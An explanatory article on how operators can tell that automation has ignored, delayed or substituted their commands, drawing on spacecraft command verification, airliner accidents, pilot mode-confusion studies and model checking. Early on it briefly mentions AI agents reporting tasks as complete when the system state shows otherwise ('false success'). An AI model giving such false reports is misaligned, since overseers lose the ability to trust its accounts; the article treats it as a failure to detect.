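# How Operators Can Tell That an Automated System Has Stopped Carrying Out Their Commands

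## What it means for a command to be carried out

An automated system is a machine or program that turns a person's commands into actions. The operator is the person who gives those commands and is responsible for the result, such as a pilot using an autopilot or a controller in charge of a satellite. Operators often cannot see the action itself, so they depend on feedback, which is information about what the system did. Much of this feedback comes from the same equipment that received the command, so an operator can believe a command was carried out when it was not.

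Aviation, spaceflight and industry have dealt with this problem for decades. It now also arises with AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps, for example by searching files or running code. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, passes it the operator's messages and runs the tool calls it writes, so an instruction can fail in the harness as well as in the model.

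### One command, stage by stage

When a controller on the ground orders a satellite to switch on a heater, the command counts as issued once it is sent, which the ground computer's log can confirm. It counts as received when the satellite's radio picks it up, and as accepted when the on-board software has checked it and found no errors. ECSS (2008), the European body that writes standards for space projects, lists a wrong length, a failed checksum and an invalid address as reasons to reject a command. Only the satellite can report receipt or acceptance. Execution has started when the software signals the heater's switch, and the command is complete when the switch has closed and current flows, although the heater still has to stay on afterward.

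An acknowledgement confirms only that a command has reached a particular stage. ECSS requires a check at acceptance for every command except those that hardware executes alone. Checks at later stages are optional, but a failure at any stage must either trigger a report or show clearly in the telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to the ground. A controller who receives an acceptance report and no further reports is therefore relying on the spacecraft's ability to report a failure. The draft revision, ECSS (2024), keeps a clause on verification.

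The source of a report matters more at later stages. The software that signalled the switch can correctly report that it sent the signal even if the switch has jammed. For completion, ECSS therefore asks for telemetry taken at the device level, such as a hardware measurement that reaches the ground unprocessed. A current sensor on the heater circuit would provide this kind of independent feedback, which is evidence of a command's effect from a source other than the component that had to produce that effect.

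Armitage and Kalicharan, who work on spacecraft control software at the company Terma, point out in *Advanced Telecommand Verification* that a measurement carries no reference to the command, so the current might have risen for some other reason. An explicit stage message almost always belongs to only one command. They see good reason to use both the measurement and the message to verify completion.

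Ordinary acknowledgements do not show whether a command's effect lasts. If a controller switches on a heater and an on-board routine switches it off ten minutes later, the acknowledgements were all accurate, but the controller still wrongly believes the heater is on. Armitage and Kalicharan describe one remedy in SCOS2000, the European Space Agency's control software. The software can treat a change in a measured value as an error unless someone has recently sent a command that would cause it.

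### Ignored, delayed and substituted commands

The system never carries out an ignored command, carries out a delayed command too late, and does something else in place of a substituted command.

A command can be too late only if it has a deadline. ECSS requires every spacecraft command to have a known maximum duration, so that ground controllers can tell when to send the next one. Without such a limit, an operator can't tell a delayed command from an ignored one. Operators also change their minds. If a controller orders the heater on and then orders it off before any confirmation arrives, the first command is no longer needed, but it hasn't been ignored. SCOS2000 gives such commands a separate status, "superseded".

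When a system openly rejects a command and shows an error, the operator knows the command was not carried out and can try something else. The three failures are dangerous because they can happen without any such signal.

A false report is an untrue message about what became of a command. It can accompany any of the three failures, as when the system reports an ignored command as complete, a late one as on time, or a substitute as the action ordered. When an AI agent reports a task as done but the state of the system shows otherwise, this is usually called false success. An operator can also lose track of a command without any false report. None of the three accident reports below lists a false report as a cause. The crews had either no feedback or feedback too faint to notice in the time they had.

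### Bilbao, 2001: ignored

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia Airbus A320 from Barcelona was landing at Bilbao in gusty wind with 143 people aboard. In the last seconds, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, the small levers that replace the control column in this aircraft, to raise the nose and slow the descent. The nose did not come up. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose down at about 1,200 feet per minute, and the front landing gear collapsed. Twenty-five people were injured, one seriously, and the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair.

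*Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), a report by Spain's accident investigators, CIAIAC, bases its explanation on modes. A mode is a state of the automation that determines what a given input will do. In an A320, computers rather than cables connect the sidestick to the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down. In ground mode, the elevators follow the stick directly. In flight mode, the stick position sets a target vertical acceleration, and the computers move the elevators as far as needed to achieve it.

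The stick takes on a third meaning when the computers detect that the wing's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is about to become too steep and may cause a stall. The stick then selects an angle of attack within a permitted band. The same pull on the stick can thus be three different commands, and a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind is experiencing mode confusion. For spacecraft, ECSS rules this out by requiring a command to keep the same definition for the whole mission.

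The protection at Bilbao did not wait for the angle of attack α to become dangerous. It worked with an anticipated angle,

α(anticipated) = α + f · dα/dt,

and it activated when that sum exceeded a threshold, 12° with the flaps fully out. The factor f depended on the stick. It was 0 up to 5° of nose-up stick and rose to 1 at 10°, so that a hard pull gave full weight to the rate at which the angle was growing. The A320 also adds the two pilots' inputs together. Both were pulling, the sum soon passed 10°, and an updraft was pushing the angle up fast. The angle itself never exceeded 10°, but the anticipated one crossed the threshold and the protection came on. A tailwind then cut the airspeed, which the software may have treated as the start of an oscillation to damp by lowering the nose.

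CIAIAC found that the pilots' actions "were ignored by the logic of the control system". The elevators moved by up to 3°, so the computers limited the command rather than discarding it. The command still counts as ignored because the flare the pilots ordered never happened.

The episode took about five seconds. The pilots could see the runway coming up, and they heard two "sink rate" warnings and a "dual input" announcement, meaning both sticks were in use. None of these alerts concerned the protection. The captain selected full thrust below 50 feet to abort the landing, but this was too late for the idling engines to respond. The crew could tell that the aircraft was not responding, but had little chance of working out why. Even if they had known, switching the protection off would have been awkward, because it meant pushing the stick forward while sinking towards the ground.

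Afterwards Airbus fed the recorded stick movements and the reconstructed winds into a simulation. The simulated aircraft behaved as the real one had, so the real aircraft had worked as designed. Airbus then removed the rate term from the A320's software and made the protection easier to cancel below 200 feet.

### Warsaw, 1993: delayed

Lufthansa flight 2904, another A320, landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. The crew had added 20 knots to the approach speed because of reported wind shear, and an unexpectedly strong tailwind further increased the plane's speed over the ground. They banked right to counter the crosswind and touched down on one set of main wheels.

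An A320 stops using spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's logic blocked them until it detected a landing. The reversers could operate only when enough weight was on both main landing-gear legs to compress their shock absorbers. The spoilers could operate under the same condition, or when both sets of main wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The times below come from flight recorder data in the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

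| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main wheels touch the runway |
| 15:33:52–53 | 1,110–1,200 m | Crew has the reverser levers at full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main wheels touch |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers stand fully open |
| 15:34:00 | 1,755 m | Reversers begin to move |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Engines reach full reverse thrust |
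| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The engines reached full reverse thrust nine or ten seconds after the crew commanded it, about 700 metres or more further on. The wheel brakes, which could work only once the wheels had picked up speed, began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down, and the wet surface made them less effective. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

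The pilot flying tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, noticed almost at once that they did nothing and asked his colleague for help, but he did not know why they were not working. According to the Commission, the bounce on the right wheels gave the crew the false impression that both sides had touched down. The design also gave them no way to override the lock-out.

Knowing the reason might still have saved the crew. The Commission thought that breaking off the landing was justified and still feasible, and it criticised the crew for trying only to brake in the seconds before the left wheels touched. A crew that knows its brakes will start working in ten seconds can decide whether to break off the landing, rather than keep waiting because it expects them to work at any moment.

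The Commission listed the crew's decisions first among the causes and the design of the braking logic second. A later formal causal analysis by RVS, Peter Ladkin's research group at the University of Bielefeld, found fundamental factors that the Commission had described in its text but left out of its list of causes. This disagreement about how to divide the blame does not affect the recorded delay.

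### Stockholm, 1991: substituted

SAS flight 751 left Stockholm for Copenhagen on 27 December 1991 with ice on its wings. The ice broke off at lift-off and damaged both engines. Twenty-five seconds after the captain began to raise the nose, the right engine started to surge: the airflow through its compressor broke down repeatedly, causing bangs and jolts. Reducing thrust normally stops a surge, but the surging continued after the captain pulled the right throttle back somewhat.

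The pilot was working against a system that nobody at SAS knew about. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-81, had what its maker later called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR). Some airlines cut thrust shortly after take-off to reduce noise on the ground, and ATR was designed to restore it if an engine failed during that manoeuvre. SAS did not use the manoeuvre, but the system came as standard. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) reconstructs what ATR did.

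ATR activated when the two engines differed by at least 0.25 in pressure ratio and 7% in fan speed. The first surge produced differences of 0.286 and 19.4%. Within a second, the automatic throttle had switched from holding the levers still to targeting the higher thrust used for an aborted landing. About ten seconds after the surge, the levers began to move slowly forward. They moved together, so the surging engine got more thrust too.

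The captain pulled back the right lever about eight seconds later, when the levers had advanced by about 7% of their travel. He moved it back by about 10%, leaving it only 3% below its position before ATR came on. When he let go, the advance resumed, so the automation increased thrust after he had ordered less. Both engines broke up within two seconds of each other, 78 seconds into the flight. The crew glided the aircraft down to a field, where it broke into three pieces. All 129 people aboard survived.

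Unlike the Bilbao pilots, this crew had indications of what the automation was doing. ATR had no warning lamp, but a label on the mode display changed from "CLMP" to "EPR G/A", one button light went out and another came on, and the levers moved. Nobody noticed these changes. The aircraft was shaking, the engine instruments were hard to read, and the new label would have meant little to pilots who had never heard of ATR. SAS had the manuals that described the system, one of them under a heading about noise abatement. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation considered that pilots who knew of ATR would have had a better chance of spotting the change.

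How much ATR contributed is less certain. The Board could not establish whether the missing 7% would have stopped the surging, but it concluded that both engines would probably have survived if thrust had been reduced enough on the right and held steady on the left. It attributed the accident to the airline's failure to make sure the wings were free of ice, and listed ATR as a contributing cause.

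### When an override is the safe choice

All three systems had good reasons to exist. In July 2012, the kind of protection that activated at Bilbao came on in an Air France A321 approaching Paris, after an undetected loss of speed. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by France's accident investigators, the BEA, records that the flight ended without damage. A rule that automation must always do exactly as ordered would have removed the protection from that flight too, and would let a pilot open the thrust reversers in mid-air.

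Operators need to be able to tell when an override is happening. ECSS, for example, expects spacecraft to act on their own when something fails but requires them to report unambiguously what they did. It also requires that ground operators be able to override any autonomous function on board.

The second requirement is of little use without the first. The captain of SAS 751 could have disconnected the automatic throttle immediately with a switch on the throttle lever, but had no reason to think of pressing it. After the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration left ATR in place and ordered a change to the flight manual. The change added a warning that a surge could activate ATR, and made disconnecting the automatic throttle the first step if an engine surged on take-off.

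## How operators lose track of what automation is doing

Pilots lose track of automation they use on every flight, as well as unfamiliar systems like the one on SAS 751. Most research on this concerns the flight management system, the computers that can steer an airliner along a planned route from take-off to landing.

Pilots command the automation in two places. They set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, on the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons. They enter a whole route, with speeds and altitudes, on a keyboard unit with a small screen, and the system then follows that route without further commands. Short labels on each pilot's main flight display show which modes are active.

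### One knob, two results

In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, use the crash to show how a pilot can change an aircraft's mode without realising it.

It began with an input that could have two results. When a pilot selected a lower altitude on the panel, the A320 normally stayed in its current mode. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, the same turn of the knob switched it to open descent mode.

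As an A320 nears a selected altitude, it automatically switches into a phase called altitude acquisition. The knob had its second effect only in that phase. The pilot at Bangalore probably did not know that the aircraft was close enough to the selected altitude to have entered this phase.

In open descent, the engines go to idle, and the aircraft maintains speed by lowering its nose and ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. A label on the display shows the new mode, but a pilot who expects no change has little reason to read it, and this pilot apparently missed it. The crew continued as if the old mode were still active. They discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, when it was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

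Sarter and Woods inferred what the pilot knew from what he did, so their account of his knowledge is less certain than their account of the aircraft's logic. But the sequence is typical of mode confusion. An input has different effects in different modes, the mode changes without a deliberate command, the display shows the change only faintly, and the operator keeps acting as if the old mode were active.

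Simpler machines changed mode only when someone operated them. A flight management system also changes mode when it reaches a programmed target, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, as at Bilbao, so a pilot can make an error by doing nothing. The other pilot can change the mode too. On a Boeing 737-300, pulling either control column can replace the selected climb mode with one that holds the current rate of climb.

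Displays can add to the confusion. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or an angle of descent in the same window, depending on the mode. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, although no pilot would confuse the two when spoken. Engineers can use formal models of the design to look for some of these problems in advance.

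### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

After several years of surveys, interviews and simulator studies, Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, summed up what pilots and instructors had told them: cockpit automation was strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time was short.

The automation was strong, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without a new command, and silent, meaning it showed little of what it was doing or would do next. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." Another was "I know there is some way to get it to do what I want." A pilot who says this knows what the automation should do but can't find the input to make it do so, often while busy with other urgent work.

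An automation surprise occurs when automation does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator has a gap in their understanding of how it works, and feedback is weak. Each of these conditions makes the others worse. For example, weak feedback also keeps pilots from learning from experience and closing that gap in their understanding.

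Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, even though the displays have often shown the relevant data for some time. A crew realises something is wrong when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

The aircraft's motion gives the crew independent feedback that reveals the error whatever they believed about the mode. But this feedback comes only after the unwanted action has begun, and the time left to correct it depends on where the aircraft is. A missed descent at cruising altitude leaves the crew minutes, whereas the crew at Bangalore had seconds.

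Woods and Sarter's conclusion is a judgment drawn from many incidents and studies, and they do not count how often crews notice from each source. The experiments below give firmer numbers on what pilots know about their automation and what they look at.

### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a Boeing 737-300 training simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and the other six were experienced pilots about to finish their training on it. An instructor took the other seat and also acted as air traffic controller. An observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. During quiet stretches of the hour-long flight, the pilots answered questions about how the system would behave.

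Fewer than six of the pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the pilots had to explain how they would abort it at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, this system moves the throttle levers towards take-off thrust and pushes them forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it.

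Sixteen of the 20 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle. Three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. Of the four who gave the right answer at once, one thought the step was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if it were skipped. Without it, the levers would have behaved much as they did on SAS 751.

The pilots only described the abort, so the result may overstate how many would have failed in practice. Two of them suggested holding the levers back by hand as a precaution. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who didn't expect the levers to move would think of this in time.

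In other tasks, the automation appeared to the pilot to ignore a command. Seven pilots, including five of the six newcomers, entered new targets at least once without switching on a mode that would act on them. Eight pilots switched on the automatic approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start to descend. Five of these eight had flown the 737-300 in service.

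In these cases the system had received the input and responded correctly, but the pilots had left out part of what it needed. An operator who sees no response therefore can't conclude that the automation has failed to obey, because the command may have been incomplete for the current mode.

The study also covered what would happen if a pilot commanded too steep a climb. The aircraft would drop the requested rate and switch to a mode that kept its airspeed safe, but 11 of the 20 pilots could not say that this would happen. Pilots were also asked how to leave the approach mode if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven knew no way to do it, and only three knew all three ways. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work.

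Late in the flight, the observer switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at it. Nobody measured the delays exactly, but Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a failure.

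During the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots overrate their understanding of the automation, because they can get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods and rarely meet situations that would expose the gaps in their knowledge. If so, surveys that ask pilots how well they understand their automation will underestimate these gaps.

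Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found similar gaps in a larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, which analysed questionnaires from 178 airline pilots. Each pilot read three of five short cases in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and listed possible explanations.

| What the pilot did | What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
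|---|---|---|
| Turned sharply to join the radio beam along the runway's centreline | Flew through the beam and tried to rejoin it from the other side | 83% |
| Selected a new, lower altitude just as the aircraft began to level off | Kept climbing | 49% |
| Selected a turn immediately after take-off | Flew straight on | 48% |
| Entered a change of runway | Kept its heading and did not join the new approach | 29% |
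| Programmed a descent with altitude limits along the way | Missed the limits | 21% |

Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to how far each case departs from flying by hand. The first case makes sense to anyone who can fly, because a human pilot who turns too late or too fast will also overshoot the beam. The second case, in which the aircraft had already entered altitude-capture mode and was no longer responding to new inputs, has no equivalent in manual flying. The last two depend on calculations and stored data that the pilot cannot easily see.

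Flying experience did not predict performance, nor did experience with automation or the source of a pilot's training. The pilots answered on paper, and some cases may not have applied to the aircraft they flew, which could have lowered their scores. Not having to fly while answering could have raised them.

### Whether pilots look at the mode display

A pilot may understand a mode well and still fail to notice that it is active. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens studied this by tracking pilots' eyes, and published the results in 2007. Mumaw (2000) describes the design in *What's it doing now?*. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers included changes of runway, altitude and speed that required the pilots to attend to the automation.

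Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report how often the pilots failed to look at the mode label within 20 seconds of a change:

| Kind of mode change | Changes after which the pilot did not look |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
| It happened automatically, and the pilot could expect it | 31% |
| It happened automatically, and the pilot had less reason to expect it | 40% |

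The first figure matters most for checking commands. After a third of their own mode selections, the pilots did not look at the label showing whether the system had entered the mode they wanted. They may have taken the button press itself as confirmation.

Pilots often failed to report a wrong mode label even when they looked at it. Three times during each flight, the researchers displayed a false label that did not fit the phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. The eye tracker recorded the pilot looking at the false label on 31 of the 60 occasions, but a pilot called it out as wrong only once.

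In another test, the researchers got the aircraft into a cruise mode called VNAV ALT, in which it would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the right mode before that point. Nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but did not change the mode. For the other seven, either the pilot never looked at the label or the eye tracker lost the data.

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, offer two explanations for the nine. The pilots may not have registered which mode they were looking at, or may not have known how that mode behaved. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. Eye tracking can't show which explanation is right, because people can look at one thing while thinking about another. It can also miss what a pilot sees in peripheral vision, so a recorded failure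 to look does not always mean the pilot was unaware of the change.

Many airlines train pilots to call out each mode change, which should make both pilots check the display. In 2006, Björklund and colleagues published a test of this practice in which six crews made 12 flights in a Boeing 737 simulator. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the modes changed 521 times and the pilots made 146 callouts. Pilots had looked at the mode label before only 32 of those callouts and made the other 114 without checking it.

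A pilot who has just pressed a button can call out the expected mode from memory. To the other pilot this sounds like confirmation, but the callout contains no new evidence about the aircraft. It is like an acknowledgement from a component that hasn't measured the result.

Pilots generally spend little time looking at the mode labels. In the studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots on automatic approaches spent between 2% and 5% of their time looking at the labels, and between 11% and 31% looking at the aircraft's attitude. The share can rise when pilots have a reason to look. In an A320 study of go-arounds, where the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, both pilots spent 16% of their time looking at the labels.

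### Displays that are harder to miss

Designers can try using vibration to alert pilots who overlook small labels. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested this in a study published in 1999. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner with small vibrating devices on one wrist, which signalled mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. One group had only the vibrations, another had only the usual labels, and a third had both. The pilots also had to fly the aircraft and watch for other events, such as nearby traffic.

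Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that pilots alerted by vibrations on the wrist detected nearly every change, even when they were busiest, and did no worse at their other tasks. The vibration's position on the inner or outer wrist showed which of two kinds of change had occurred, and the pilots misread only seven of 168 vibrations.

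The pilots who received vibrations also reacted sooner. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* gives their reaction time for one event as about two seconds, compared with about five for pilots who had only the labels. For most other events, they reacted about one second sooner. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using the arm that received it for something else, and the normal shaking of a cockpit might mask the signal.

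In a related experiment, Mark Nikolic and Sarter gave pilots visual cues at the edge of their field of view, such as a strip of light along the bottom of the screens. These cues also improved detection, but pilots under heavy load still missed many changes. A later study found that such cues are much less effective against a moving background with similar colours, which modern cockpits usually have.

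The experiments are strong evidence that vibration can alert pilots to a change better than a small label can, but they are less informative about whether pilots would then respond correctly. Nine pilots in the 747 study had already looked at the VNAV ALT label and done nothing, so a vibration that drew their eyes to the same label might not have helped them understand it. The pilots in the vibration study also knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task. The 737 crews in the callout study went through more than 40 mode changes per flight on average. If every one caused a vibration, pilots might well learn to ignore most of them.

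A display can also make a mode's meaning easier to see. Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* describes a design that keeps the usual labels and adds green rectangles around the values the automation is controlling. If the airspeed has no rectangle, the automation is not controlling it. Pilots no longer have to remember what each abbreviation implies for speed or altitude.

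Sarter and Woods suggested going further and showing what the automation has done and what it will do next if nothing else changes. Such a forecast would have helped the pilots in VNAV ALT, because it could have shown the aircraft staying level past its descent point. A forecast is harder to build than a new label because the automation's next action often depends on events that have not happened yet, such as a new instruction from a controller.

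### What training can and cannot do

Experience with the aircraft helped with some of the problems that Sarter and Woods found. Five of the six newcomers forgot to activate a mode at least once, compared with only two of the 14 experienced pilots. Pilots can encounter this error often and learn from it, since the aircraft soon fails to go where they want.

Experience helped less with situations that rarely occur in service. The two groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks and questions in the scenario. Mauro and colleagues found no link between experience and good explanations. Years of flying apparently don't teach pilots much about situations they seldom meet, especially when the automation gives them little information to learn from.

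Teaching pilots more facts in the classroom is only a partial solution. After the simulated flight, three of the pilots who had forgotten to disconnect the automatic throttle could correctly describe how it worked during take-off, but they had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods therefore wanted pilots to rehearse the difficult transitions between modes, and to continue training after qualifying on an aircraft.

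Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to teach than the time available. Some airlines taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. When training became more efficient, airlines under economic pressure tended to shorten courses rather than prepare pilots better.

Mumaw and colleagues reviewed research on training in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sport. They concluded that urging pilots to be more vigilant will not work, because people's attention to a monitoring task can decline in as little as 15 minutes. They also did not find a pattern of eye movements across the whole cockpit that distinguishes skilled pilots and that others could copy.

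Mumaw and colleagues recommend teaching pilots to predict what they should see. A pilot who knows which mode should be active before the descent has a reason to check the mode label then, and will recognise a wrong one. Crews can also agree beforehand what the automation should do and how large a deviation one pilot should point out to the other. Mumaw and colleagues propose repeated cycles of theory, briefing, simulator practice and debriefing. They consider this method promising, though they base that judgment mainly on training for related skills.

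Mumaw and colleagues point out that no pilot can be fully aware of the situation during the busiest parts of a flight. Training can direct a pilot's limited attention to the right place more often, but a design that depends on the crew noticing every change will still fail sometimes.

### Giving the automation less to do

Pilots already limit the automation themselves. Sarter and Woods asked pilots to follow a radio bearing away from an airport at low altitude. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots used a simple mode on the control panel, while five of the six newcomers programmed the route through the keyboard. The panel modes are quicker to set and generally respond only to direct commands. When the task was an unplanned descent from cruising altitude, where there was more time, most of the experienced pilots preferred to program it.

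This is a sensible habit, but a crew that switches to a simpler mode may lose a safeguard. Open descent, the mode in use at Bangalore, ignores the altitude limits in the programmed route.

Designers could also remove modes. Sarter and Woods favoured fewer, simpler modes, but noted that airlines want different functions and that different methods of flying suit different conditions. Mauro and colleagues doubt that manufacturers can simplify the automation much, because it has to operate the aircraft in a complex environment with little help from the pilot.

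Another option is to make the system reject or question an input that looks wrong. Sarter and Woods argued that the system would then need information about what the pilot intended, and often about the wider situation, to judge whether the input was appropriate. Without that information, it might question nearly everything the pilot did.

The case for limiting authority is stronger when automation can act forcefully on false information. Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2024) call such automation "wrong, strong, and silent". Its actions would be right if the world were as its data and logic represent it. The braking logic at Warsaw partly fits this description, since it treated an aircraft on the runway as if it were still in the air.

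Dekker and Woods discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed all 346 people aboard. In both, a faulty reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crews could see and feel the aircraft pitching down, so they had evidence that something was wrong, but they had to identify the cause and stop it while the software kept counteracting their control inputs.

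Boeing kept MCAS but reduced its authority. The revised software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Airbus similarly kept the A320's protection but reduced its authority after Bilbao.

Changes like these protect a crew that hasn't yet worked out what the automation is doing, which better labels or training can't guarantee. They also keep most of the automation's benefits. But in both cases the manufacturer made the change after an accident showed which action was dangerous.

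## Finding hidden mode changes by analysing the design

Airbus changed the A320's protection after the Bilbao accident, and Boeing changed MCAS after two crashes. Engineers can find some dangerous mode changes earlier, before a system is built. They describe how the machine changes modes and how an operator would expect it to change, then search for a sequence of events that would leave the machine in a different mode from the one the operator expects.

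### Identical controls, different outcomes

Asaf Degani, a researcher on human-machine interaction, once set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was engaged. On a downhill exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal, expecting to coast. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control began driving it again, and he lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

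In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) explain the incident with a finite state machine, which describes a device as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. If the cruise control is on but has no set speed, the car keeps slowing when the driver lifts his foot off the pedal. If it is engaged and the driver has been overriding it with the pedal, the car slows only to the set speed. The switches were in the same position in both states, and the car had no indicator to show which state it was in. Even a driver who understood the device perfectly had to remember which buttons he had pressed to predict what the car would do.

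The device followed fixed rules, but to the driver it was non-deterministic because the same action could have two different results even when the visible information was the same. Andre and Degani argue that a display should let the operator tell the states apart without relying on memory.

Degani and Michael Heymann later described a similar problem in an autopilot. In this line of work, analysts write two models. The machine model lists the machine's real states and transitions. The user model, which is usually simpler, lists the states and transitions the operator has in mind. The display links the two models because the operator uses it to judge which state the machine is in.

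### A level-off that disappeared

In 1995, Everett Palmer of NASA published a case study called "Oops, it didn't arm", drawn from a study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) retells and analyses the case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed the autopilot to level off there. The captain also selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically entered altitude capture, the mode that brings the aircraft smoothly into level flight.

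A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot switched from capturing the altitude back to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's explanation was wrong. The level-off had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it on entering altitude capture. Until then, the captain could adjust the climb rate without affecting the level-off, but afterwards the same adjustment cancelled it. The only sign of this vulnerable state was that the label "ALT" had disappeared from the mode display's window for armed modes.

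### Running the two models together

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, started with a model of how a pilot might plausibly think the system works. In this model, one setting controls how the aircraft climbs, and another controls whether the climb has a limit. Once set, the limit stays in place until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot cancels it.

This model has no altitude capture mode, but that isn't necessarily a fault. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) points out that a pilot may know about the capture mode and regard it as just the way the autopilot carries out the level-off. The omission matters only if the missing detail ever changes what the pilot should expect.

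The table shows simplified versions of both models, without the buttons for arming the level-off and holding the current altitude. Each cell gives the effect of an event in a particular state.

| State | Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: climbing, nothing armed | No change | No change | No change |
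| Machine: climbing, level-off armed | No change | Starts levelling off | Holds altitude |
| Machine: levelling off | Climbs, nothing armed | No change | Holds altitude |
| User model: no level-off set | No change | No change | No change |
| User model: level-off set | No change | No change | Holds altitude |

To run the models together, an analyst combines them into a composite model whose states are pairs (m, u), where m is the machine's state and u is the state in the user model. An event e changes both at once:

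(m, u) → (M(m, e), U(u, e)),

where M and U are the two sets of transitions. The analyst also has to define agreement. Here the pair agrees if the user model has a level-off set exactly when the machine is either armed or levelling off, since in both of those states the aircraft is on course to stop at the chosen altitude.

The search begins with a starting pair, applies every possible event to it, and repeats this for each new pair it reaches. With a finite number of states it must eventually run out of new pairs. One of the paths it explores is the captain's:

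| Event | Machine | User model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, nothing armed | No level-off set | Yes |
| Pilot arms the level-off | Climbing, level-off armed | Level-off set | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Levelling off | Level-off set | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Climbing, nothing armed | Level-off set | No |

The models diverge at the last step, although the aircraft is still below 5,000 feet and nothing looks wrong yet. Rushby used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a Stanford program that performs this kind of exhaustive search, known as model checking, to check a fuller version. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time.

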